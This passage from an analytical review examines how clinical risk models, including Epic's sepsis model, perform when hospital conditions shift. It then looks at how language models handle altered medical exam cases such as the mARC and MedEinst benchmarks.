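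Other models ranked patients about as well during the pandemic as before it. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied models for delirium (sudden confusion), sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes. They trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital and followed all six through 2021. The AUROCs did not differ significantly between years. At the specialist centre, the sepsis model's AUROC was 0.974 in 2019 and 0.984 in 2021.

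How the researchers scored the models may have contributed to this stability. Hospital billing codes do not show when sepsis or delirium began, so the researchers evaluated each prediction at the end of the patient's stay, using the whole record. That record may have contained signs of the illness and its treatment, although the researchers removed inputs they thought revealed the diagnosis. Recognizing an illness that has already occurred is easier than predicting one. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a health software company, and were evaluating their own models.

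The models' alerts changed even though their AUROC was stable. At the community hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while sepsis occurred in 1.7% of patients in both years. The increase began before the pandemic, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think it is linked to longer patient records, which gave the model more observations that could trigger an alert. The specialist centre's records also grew longer, but its alert rate stayed the same.

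The researchers nevertheless concluded that the models were as useful as before, because their *net benefit* had not changed significantly. This measure subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the number of cases found:

net benefit = (cases found − false alarms × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients

In the formula, t is the predicted risk at which staff would act. The sepsis model at the community hospital issued an alert when the predicted risk reached 2.67%. At that threshold, finding one case is worth about 36 false alarms. If all 53 extra alerts were false, they would be as harmful as missing about 1.5 cases in every 1,000 patients. The formula assumes that staff respond to the last alert as carefully as to the first, which becomes less likely as false alarms increase.

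### Two external validations reported in 2026

Performance can fall further when a model is used in a setting less like the one it was trained in. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model that estimates risk in pregnancy from readings such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose. The researchers trained it on Asian data sets, after removing 1,987 duplicate records that could have put the same case in both the training and test data. They then tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria.

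The AUROC was 0.964 on the original data and 0.865 in Nigeria. With the threshold set to correctly classify 80% of women not at high risk, the model found 96% of high-risk women in the original data and 75% in Nigeria. The average gap between predicted risks and actual frequencies grew from about 5 percentage points to 23. The choice of training data affected the AUROC about as much as the move to Nigeria did. Models trained on one public collection had an AUROC of 0.920 in Nigeria, and those trained on another had 0.816.

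The model did worst among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. Its AUROC there was 0.581, and it wrongly flagged two-thirds of the women in this group who were not at high risk. The model may have misapplied what it had learned, treating high glucose as a danger sign when that sign was less reliable in Nigeria. Yesil also reports that simpler models such as logistic regression held up better than the original combination of several methods, which would fit this explanation. But the group was small, and its AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.73, so the model may have been somewhat useful there or worse than chance.

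*AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a systematic review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of models that predict whether a patient's temperature will drop below 36 °C during surgery. The review pooled 28 studies with 60,796 patients. The pooled C-index, which is the same as the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.84 on training data and in internal validation, but 0.76 in external validation.

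Overfitting does not seem to explain the drop, although Yesil attributes it to that. An overfitted model should already do worse on other patients from the same hospital, and these models did not. Their performance fell when they were tested at other hospitals, as in the hospital marker example. The difference of 0.08 is also not necessarily the average loss for a model used at a new hospital, because not every study includes an external test and the pooled figures may therefore come from different sets of models.

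The models' scores at the hospitals where they were developed may overstate how well they would predict in practice. Many of them used data from the operation itself, including its total duration, which nobody knows until it ends. The duration is in the stored records that researchers use for testing, but it isn't available when an anaesthetist needs a warning.

### What retraining recovers

Retraining an outdated model on more recent patients helped in Boston but did not close the gap. When Guo and colleagues added patients from 2011 to 2016 to the training data, the AUROC for 2017–2019 rose by up to 0.049, depending on the outcome predicted. The updated networks still scored up to 0.071 below networks trained on patients from 2017–2019. A hospital cannot completely close this remaining gap because it cannot train on patients it has yet to admit.

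Guo and colleagues also tested methods meant to make a model robust before conditions change. One was invariant risk minimization, which had helped the text classifiers described earlier when a planted cue became misleading. In Boston, neither this method nor four others did consistently better than ordinary training on the same years. Such methods look for patterns that hold in every period of the training data, so they don't filter out a signal that was steady until 2016 and changed afterwards.

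Subasri and colleagues found that updating the Toronto model after their detector identified a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. Updating every 120 days with data from the previous 60 gave the best results. Longer training made the model lose useful patterns from earlier years. Unlike detection, retraining requires outcomes, and the 60-day window was partly meant to allow for delays in recording them.

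The paper reports that retraining improved AUROC by 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. If the retrained model had scored 0.85, the unchanged one would have scored 0.41, worse than guessing, even though the detector found no overall shift in that period. The figure may be a misprint. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best settings using the same months in which they measured the benefit, which would exaggerate it. The study therefore supports retraining after a shift but gives no reliable estimate of how much it helps.

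Whether more data helped depended on which hospitals it came from. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by about 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. But when Subasri and colleagues tuned a model on increasing amounts of community data, it became steadily worse at the academic hospitals. One academic hospital got its best result when another academic hospital's data was left out. A hospital that updates a shared model for its own patients can therefore make it less accurate at other hospitals.

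Retraining also costs money and takes time. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite expert labelling of new cases, computing and regulatory hurdles, and propose a model that should need retraining less often. Their method fits one model to each past period and one to current patients, then treats mixtures of these models as possible descriptions of the future. It discards mixtures that predict poorly for current patients and chooses the model whose worst error across the remaining mixtures is smallest.

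Xiong and colleagues tested their method on predictions of suicide attempts, using records from hospitals in Massachusetts and North Carolina. The Massachusetts records, from 2005 to 2021, covered both a change of diagnostic codes and the pandemic. They report that their model performed more stably than the alternatives. The method depends on the future resembling some mixture of the past and present. It could prepare a model for the return of an older pattern of illness, but a new laboratory kit that reports values on a different scale could still immediately make the model's predictions wrong.

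## Medical systems observed in use

In most known cases where conditions changed while a hospital was using a model, nobody measured the model's accuracy both before and after the change. This limits what should be the most direct evidence of a shift's effects, since clinicians act on the predictions of models in use while the hospital keeps changing.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies electronic record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which repeatedly estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis. The model is a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a score, here from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

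Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when a Michigan team published an external validation. The team had run it on 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic, and found an AUROC of 0.63. Of every 1,000 hospitalizations, 66 involved sepsis. The model alerted on 181, including 22 of the sepsis cases, and missed the other 44. Picking 181 hospitalizations at random would have found 12. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

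Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The two tests differed in what they measured as well as in where the model was used, so the move to a new hospital may not explain the whole gap. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

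Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. The choice of threshold cannot explain the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it already did. The objection about tuning is stronger, because adjusting the model's weights to local patients could have improved its ranking of them. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit, but the model raised alerts in 38 hospitalizations for each such patient.

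A later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, explains much of the difference between the scores. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the model on 77,582 hospitalizations three times, each time counting fewer of its predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
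| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalizations, so the flags in the last row were no better than random picks. The original model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Much of its score therefore reflected the clinicians' own suspicions, which makes it apparent skill. Part of the drop may have occurred because an earlier cut-off leaves less information in the record, which would make a model do worse even if it never relied on the doctors.

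Where the hospital did matter, the kind of patient seems to be why. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies, one covering nine sites, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Almost none of the variation between the results was due to chance. These are differences between places at one time, so they don't show a model getting worse.

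### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a large set of decision trees instead of the regression. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic also changed the model's definition of sepsis to an international standard called Sepsis-3, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. To compare the health systems, they set the threshold at each one so that the model would find 60% of sepsis cases.

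| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to find 60% of cases | Flags that were right | Sepsis that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

The old version was still running in the background, and its AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site. The comparison somewhat favours the new version, because the researchers defined sepsis by the same standard that Epic had used to train it. The comparison also can't show how much the local retraining contributed, because every site retrained the new version.

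A hospital that copies another's threshold could miss many sepsis cases. Michigan, for example, would find far fewer than 60% of its cases if it adopted Emory's threshold of 37. The model did best where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues think it detects infections from outside the hospital more easily than those that develop on the ward. It also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

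### Alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

The best-known change in conditions for the old version came in the spring of 2020. Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient because nurses said there were too many. To investigate, Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts at four health systems, allowing at most one per patient per day (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). They aligned the hospitals' counts by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

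| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals were cancelling planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. This alone would raise the share of patients with an alert. If none of the patients who left had been setting off alerts, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share to 14%. It reached 21%, so the missing patients account for at most 5 of the 11 percentage points of the increase. The timing also suggests that their absence explains only part of the rise. Between the second and third weeks, the number of patients fell by only 3%,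 while alerts rose by 31%.

The rest of the increase must have come from the patients themselves, who were sicker. COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, and more than a quarter of those hospitalized with it in the first wave needed intensive care or died. The extra alerts may have been false alarms set off by an unfamiliar disease, or correct warnings about people in serious danger. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study shows that its behaviour changed but not whether it failed. They add that even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

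Later papers sometimes treat this as a case of declining performance. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, for example, cites the alert study to support its statement that the model may have been less reliable during the pandemic. The Michigan data are weak evidence against a collapse. Kamran and colleagues' records run to December 2020, and the AUROC before patients met the sepsis criteria was 0.62, almost the same as the 0.63 from before the pandemic. But they pooled the whole period, most of which came before COVID-19, so the average could hide a few months of poor performance.

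### The laboratory kit at Clalit

Nurses at Clalit use a risk model's predictions for the coming year to decide how often to follow up each patient. In mid-2023, Clalit noticed that LDH values were drifting and traced the drift to the test kit introduced that March. The drift kept growing for 18 months after the switch. The model uses each patient's latest LDH result, so values from the old kit would have stayed in use until patients had another test.

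To estimate the effect, Noori and colleagues ran the model every three months with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the predicted risk was off by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 percentage point for about 1%. For the great majority of patients, then, the error was too small to matter to a nurse.

This simulation compares the model's scores with its own corrected scores but compares neither set with actual admissions, so nobody knows whether the model became less accurate. Noori and colleagues present the case as monitoring that catches changes before they degrade performance, and say that drift in a more important input could have had a larger effect. That is reasonable, but they documented a covariate shift that Clalit caught early, with no measured capability failure.

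### Three deployments with measured outcomes

The US Veterans Health Administration had the outcome data to check its risk algorithm. The algorithm ranks more than five million veterans by their risk of death or hospital admission within 90 days, and several offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. The share of these high-risk labels that proved correct fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The researchers call this decline performance drift, and it added about 18,000 false positives.

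The algorithm always flags 100 of every 1,000 veterans, so when the outcome becomes rarer, a smaller proportion of its flags are correct even if it finds the same share of cases. In the first period, about 38 of every 1,000 veterans had the outcome, and the algorithm flagged 18 of them. In the last period, 30 had it and the algorithm flagged 14. It found about 48% of the cases both times. If the share had been exactly the same, the proportion of correct flags would still have dropped to about 14.4%. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from target drift, and the algorithm was about as good at identifying the veterans at risk as it had been before. This is consistent with the study's finding that the drift was no smaller when the researchers retrained the algorithm without the inputs that had shifted most.

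Another Epic model, used at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, predicts which patients will miss their appointments. Noori and colleagues matched 2.9 million of its predictions with weather records. The model's AUROC was 0.646 on ordinary days but fell by as much as 0.084, to about 0.56, during heat waves, storms and floods. Rarer outcomes can't explain the drop, because the rate of missed appointments rose by 5.5 percentage points during these events.

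Weather is one of the few changes that reverse by themselves, so this model could be compared on ordinary days and in bad weather, a comparison most other cases lack. It did better on ordinary days and still ranked patients slightly better than chance in bad weather, which is roughly what one would expect if it had lost skill. What it had learned about who tends to miss appointments was presumably less useful when the streets were flooded. The drop of 0.084 is the largest among several kinds of weather, so it probably overstates the typical drop. Noori and colleagues also did not compare the model with a simpler rule.

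They found a more dangerous problem in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, where a model called BEACON warns of failing circulation. One of its inputs is lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. Doctors test it more often in patients they are worried about, so a recent test is a sign of danger whatever the result, and the model had learned to use that sign. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, its average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could have mistaken the falling score for recovery.

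BEACON's developers looked for this effect before deployment and found little of it. Their evaluation excluded the moments when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which is when the last result is oldest, but the model has to score those moments in use. The timing of patients' tests is a spurious feature. A model that ignored it might have done better for these patients, but nobody has tested one.

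### Retinopathy screening in Thailand

In an older deployment, a Google AI system read photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The deployment is often described as a case of an AI system that worked in the laboratory and failed in the clinic. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the system at 11 clinics in Thailand.

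The system rejected any photograph that was too poor to grade. Some clinics had no room they could properly darken, and in the first six months the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Patients whose images were rejected got a referral to a specialist instead of a result, which for some meant a trip to another hospital. Slow internet connections delayed the processing of the remaining images.

The photographs differed from the ones the developers had used, so this was a covariate shift. However, the study did not find that the system misread the images it accepted. It rejected the poor ones, so patients faced delays and extra journeys instead of possible wrong answers. Later evidence supports this reading. In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai screening sites. The system found 91% of the patients with sight-threatening disease, compared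 with 85% for the specialists who read the same images, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. In 2024, Google licensed the system to companies in Thailand and India.

### Recalls and incident reports

Many clinical models never appear in regulators' records, so those records are a limited source of further cases. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that Epic's sepsis tool did not have to pass a review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that hospitals were not required to report harm from it to any central body. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws on press coverage such as the article in Becker's Hospital Review, does list the case, but the entry's title mentions only high error rates and not their cause.

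*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 FDA-authorized devices to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. This category does not identify the cause of an error, which could be a distribution shift, a programming mistake or a faulty sensor.

An incident report also usually concerns one patient, whereas a shift changes how often a model is wrong. If a model's misses rise from 20 in 100 cases to 30, no single missed case reveals the change. Detecting it requires comparing many cases from before and after the shift, which hospitals seldom do. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) write in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated once they are in use. Their baseline performance is often unclear too, since the FDA authorized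 most AI devices based on retrospective studies at a single site.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests shortening the wait for outcomes by monitoring an earlier one, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This works only if a change that affects the later outcome also affects the earlier one.

Even complete outcome data can mislead once clinicians act on a model's predictions. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) call this problem confounding by medical interventions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and staff prevent half of those cases. The records will show only 20 correct flags. Comparing this with the 40 from a silent trial would suggest that the model's precision had halved, although neither the model nor the patients had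 changed.

With sepsis, the bias can be in the opposite direction. A patient counts as a sepsis case under the Sepsis-3 criteria only if clinicians have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do both, which helps to create the diagnosis that makes the alert correct. In their validation of Epic's second version, Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated its accuracy. They found no significant change in how often sepsis occurred after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. But the old version had been sending alerts at the same hospitals for years, so its influence was already in the rates they used for comparison.

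## Controlled tests of language models on altered clinical cases

When COVID-19 arrived, so much changed in hospitals at once that it was hard to tell how each change affected Epic's sepsis model. The effect of a single change is easier to isolate in *large language models*, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to answer questions in writing. Researchers can write out a patient's case, change one detail and compare the answers.

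Recent language models make few mistakes on ordinary medical exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that three models released in 2025 (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1) each correctly answered 96% to 97% of 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. Researchers can alter clinical cases to test how far that skill depends on familiar patterns.

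### Changes that should and should not matter

Suppose a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain and trouble breathing. He and some of his relatives have had a collapsed lung before, so a doctor would suspect another one. Now suppose the case is the same, except that he has had a blood clot in a deep vein instead of a collapsed lung. That points to a clot that has travelled to the lung, which needs different treatment. A model that goes by the general picture and gives too little weight to the changed detail will still diagnose a collapsed lung, much as chess experts kept returning to a familiar checkmate.

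Other edits, such as adding that the man has just bought a fishing boat, should not change the diagnosis. Researchers need both kinds of test because a program could pass every test with irrelevant details by never changing its diagnosis, or every test with decisive details by changing it after any edit.

A model may score lower on altered cases because they are harder for anyone or because their official answers are debatable, so a lower score alone doesn't show a flaw in the model. Giving doctors the same cases helps to rule out these other explanations, but only some studies have done so.

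### The patient without a brain

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question combines a familiar cue with something that makes the usual response wrong. In some questions, a decisive fact contradicts the cue. In others, the usual response would be premature, and 53 of the 100 questions include the option of gathering more information. Still others give a reading that would normally call for treatment, along with a reason the normal threshold doesn't apply. The set doesn't include unaltered versions of the questions, so researchers cannot compare a model's answers before and after the change.

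One question describes a lethargic 40-year-old with an invented condition, "Nobrain syndrome", who has no brain or brainstem and is on life support. The patient takes warfarin and aspirin, which both increase the risk of bleeding, and a recording of brain waves lacks a normal rhythm. In medical texts, a drowsy patient on such drugs may well be bleeding into the brain and needs an urgent scan. This patient cannot have a brain bleed without a brain, so the right answer is to ask for more history.

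Kim and colleagues report in their preprint that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose plasma and vitamin K, which reverse the effect of warfarin, instead of the brain scan included as a trap. Its stated reasoning was that the lethargy and the abnormal recording suggested possible bleeding inside the skull, and that treatment should come before any scan. The model therefore chose to treat a bleed that was impossible, which goes further than scanning for one.

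This looks like a misapplied skill, since the answer would be reasonable for a patient with a brain. But an adult without a brain could not be "lethargic" in any ordinary sense, so a reader has to decide which parts of the case to take seriously. Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases. They wanted to find weaknesses in the models, not to predict clinical performance.

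Another question is set on a space station but is closer to ordinary medicine, because doctors on Earth also have patients whose normal readings are unusual. A man who has lived on the station all his life normally has a blood pressure of about 90/60. He now appears to be asleep, with a pressure of 75/59 and a slow pulse. The right answer is to try to wake him, but GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure.

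The reasoning behind the official answer is doubtful in at least one case. A four-year-old boy in a car crash was born without a left arm and has lost his right arm below the elbow. A nurse measured a very low blood pressure on the right arm. OpenAI's o1 chose to measure it again with a cuff on his forehead, which is impossible. Kim and colleagues treat the original reading as untrustworthy and give maintenance fluids as the correct answer. But a cuff normally goes around the upper arm, which this boy still has, so the reading could be accurate. If it is, he needs fluid faster than a maintenance drip supplies it. Maintenance fluids are still the best of the five options, but a doctor could choose them while believing the reading.

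The best models in this study were DeepSeek-R1, which answered 52% of questions correctly, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50% each, and o1 with 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%, and guessing would give about 20%. The models were also overconfident. When asked each question 15 times, with the patient's age changed by a few days, they often repeated the same wrong answer.

### The same questions a year later

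Largely the same group reported much better results for newer models in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, January 2026). Claude 4.1 Opus scored 0.75, compared with 0.66 for the five physicians. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning also did about as well as the physicians. All four are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. GPT-5.1 correctly rejected the forehead cuff.

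Claude's nine-point lead was not statistically significant, so it does not show that Claude was better than doctors. Because only five physicians took part, their true average could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%. Claude's range, 74% to 76%, is much narrower because it reflects repeated runs on the same 100 questions. A different set of 100 could easily move its score outside that range.

Some of the improvement could come from the models having seen the questions in training rather than from greater skill. Kim and colleagues had put the questions online by February 2025, before any of these four models was released, and their preprint included three of the questions with the answers. Shidara and colleagues did not test for this, but they could do so by writing new questions of the same kind.

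They also looked at the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. The physicians averaged 36% on these and 73% on the other 80. In the 2025 study, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right (in at least 11 of its 15 runs) on nine of the 20 and consistently wrong on eight. In the follow-up, Claude 4.1 Opus was consistently right on 11 and consistently wrong on five. The five best models were consistently right on 55% to 70% of these questions. Shidara and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models may be less prone than people to the Einstellung effect.

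That conclusion doesn't follow, because the researchers chose these questions for having been missed by most of the five physicians. Suppose all 100 questions were equally hard and each physician had a 34% chance of missing each one. By chance alone, most of the five would miss the same question about 22 times, and the physicians' average score on those questions would be about 35%. The actual figures, 20 questions and 36%, are almost the same. So these questions may not be especially hard for people, and five other physicians might score about 66% on them, much like the best models.

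### MedEinst and its pairs of cases

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, used true pairs, and many more of them. Their benchmark contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases, including the young man with chest pain. They built it from DDXPlus, a public collection of computer-generated patients, in four steps:

1. They kept patients whose correct diagnosis and its closest competitor differed in probability by less than half a percentage point.
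2. A language model turned each patient's list of symptoms into a first-person account.
3. A language model found the detail that best supported the correct diagnosis over its competitor and replaced it with one that supported the competitor. The rest of the account stayed the same.
4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the altered case, and the pair stayed in the benchmark if at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis.

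Four physicians also reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them.

Chen and colleagues report three measures. *Baseline accuracy* is the share of original cases that a model diagnoses correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share of pairs in which it diagnoses both cases correctly. Among pairs whose original case the model diagnosed correctly, the *bias trap rate* is the share in which it repeats that diagnosis for the altered case.

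| Model | Baseline accuracy | Robust accuracy | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models with more diagnostic ability have stronger expectations and are therefore more easily misled. Gemini fits this description, since it got more original cases right than Claude but fewer complete pairs. GPT-5 is an exception, with the highest baseline and robust accuracy of the 15 models tested without extra software.

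GPT-5 had a higher trap rate than Claude, but Claude was no better at reaching the right diagnosis on the altered cases. For every 100 original cases that each model diagnosed correctly, both got 29 of the altered versions right. GPT-5 repeated the original diagnosis in 52 and named a third disease in 19, while Claude repeated the original in 43 and named a third disease in 28. Across all 15 models, the trap rate rises somewhat with baseline accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.5. The share of altered cases that a model gets right after a correct original also rises with baseline accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.4, because the stronger models name a third disease less often. Chen and colleagues themselves found no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its resistance to the trap.

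A trap rate near 50% is also hard to interpret, because the original cases were so finely balanced. A model that recognized both likely diseases and chose between them at random would get 50% of the originals and 25% of the complete pairs right, and its trap rate would be 50% even though it favored neither disease. The three models in the table repeated the old diagnosis more often than chance. When they got the original right and then named one of the two diseases for the altered case, they repeated the old one 64% (GPT-5), 75% (Gemini) and 59% (Claude) of the time. So the changed detail often had too little effect on their answers.

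Even this persistence need not reflect a strong habit. The trap rate excludes cases whose original version the model got wrong, so it covers cases in which the model already leaned towards the old diagnosis. A model that ignored the changed detail and always preferred the same disease in a given pair would have a trap rate of 100%, because it would repeat its answer whenever it got the original right. It would still diagnose about half of the altered cases correctly, because in those it would prefer the new diagnosis, but none of the three measures counts these correct answers. The chess experiments gave better evidence of a habit, because the experts found the better move once the familiar one was no longer available.

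The official diagnoses are another weakness of the test. The judges knew the intended new diagnosis and only had to decide whether it was plausible and likely, while a model has to name the single most likely disease without being told the intended answer. In the chest-pain case, the man's symptoms fit either disease and he still has relatives with collapsed lungs, so a doctor would probably consider both and order a scan. No physicians took the test, so it is unknown how many would have made the same mistakes.

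There is some direct evidence that models overlook the changed detail. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its written reasoning never mentioned that detail. Chen and colleagues then built a system around a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, that had to list the evidence for and against each possible disease. The system doubled the model's robust accuracy from 12% to 24%. But it had also learned from 853 cases built in the same way, and baseline accuracy rose from 40% to 69%. When the system diagnosed the original case correctly, it also got the altered version right 35% of the time, compared with 29% for Qwen3-32B alone. Most of the gain therefore came from better diagnosis of these 49 diseases overall.

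### Removing the right option

A test-taker can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question by recognizing the right option without working through the case. To test for this, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in questions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions.

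| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o also scored between 26 and 37 percentage points lower, though the paper's text and table differ on which model had which drop. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops.

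In the original question, a test-taker only has to decide which treatment is best, but in the altered one they have to be sure that every listed treatment is wrong, including a second-best one that a doctor might accept. Bedi and colleagues are therefore not quite right that the medical reasoning is the same in both versions and that a model that reasons should do equally well on both. People would probably find the altered version harder too, but the study did not test any. The large differences between the models are more informative, because all of them faced the same extra difficulty.

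### Adding details that should make no difference

Cai, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2025) made changes that are more common in real notes. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, they removed the answer options from 512 MedQA cases and asked nine models to name the diagnosis. They then inserted ten irrelevant sentences into each case, replaced words with medical abbreviations, or rewrote the case to sound like a doctor talking. Clinicians checked a tenth of the cases with irrelevant sentences and a tenth of the rewritten ones, and found no change that should affect the diagnosis.

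The irrelevant sentences lowered scores the most. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fell from 38.9% to 29.5%. Larger models fell much less. gpt-oss-120b went from 80.9% to 79.4% and DeepSeek-R1 from 72.6% to 70.5%, differences small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1's score hardly changed with abbreviations or rewritten text.

In one case, a man has kidney failure and discoloured feet two weeks after doctors passed a tube through his arteries to treat his heart. The procedure had probably released cholesterol crystals into his blood. One of the distracting sentences added to the case says that he recently renovated his kitchen with granite countertops. Llama 3.1 8B noted that granite contains silica and diagnosed a rare complication of scleroderma, a disease of the connective tissue, which it attributed to the countertops. gpt-oss-120b gave the right diagnosis, and its written reasoning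 described the kitchen as irrelevant.

Cai and colleagues replaced the added sentences with blank space to test whether the extra length alone was lowering the models' scores. Llama's score returned to 39.0%, so the meaning of the sentences had caused the drop. Five sentences lowered scores about as much as ten, and ten lowered them more when scattered through the case than when grouped together.

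### Judging how much new information matters

Medical schools use *script concordance tests* to assess how well students revise their opinions. A question might describe a patient who may have a clot in the lung, add that the patient has just taken a long flight, and ask whether this makes a clot more likely, less likely or neither. A panel of experts answers the same questions. In the usual scoring method, the experts' most popular answer earns a full point and less popular ones earn part of a point. If six of ten experts think the new fact changes nothing and three think it makes the diagnosis slightly more likely, the first answer earns 1 point and the second earns 0.5.

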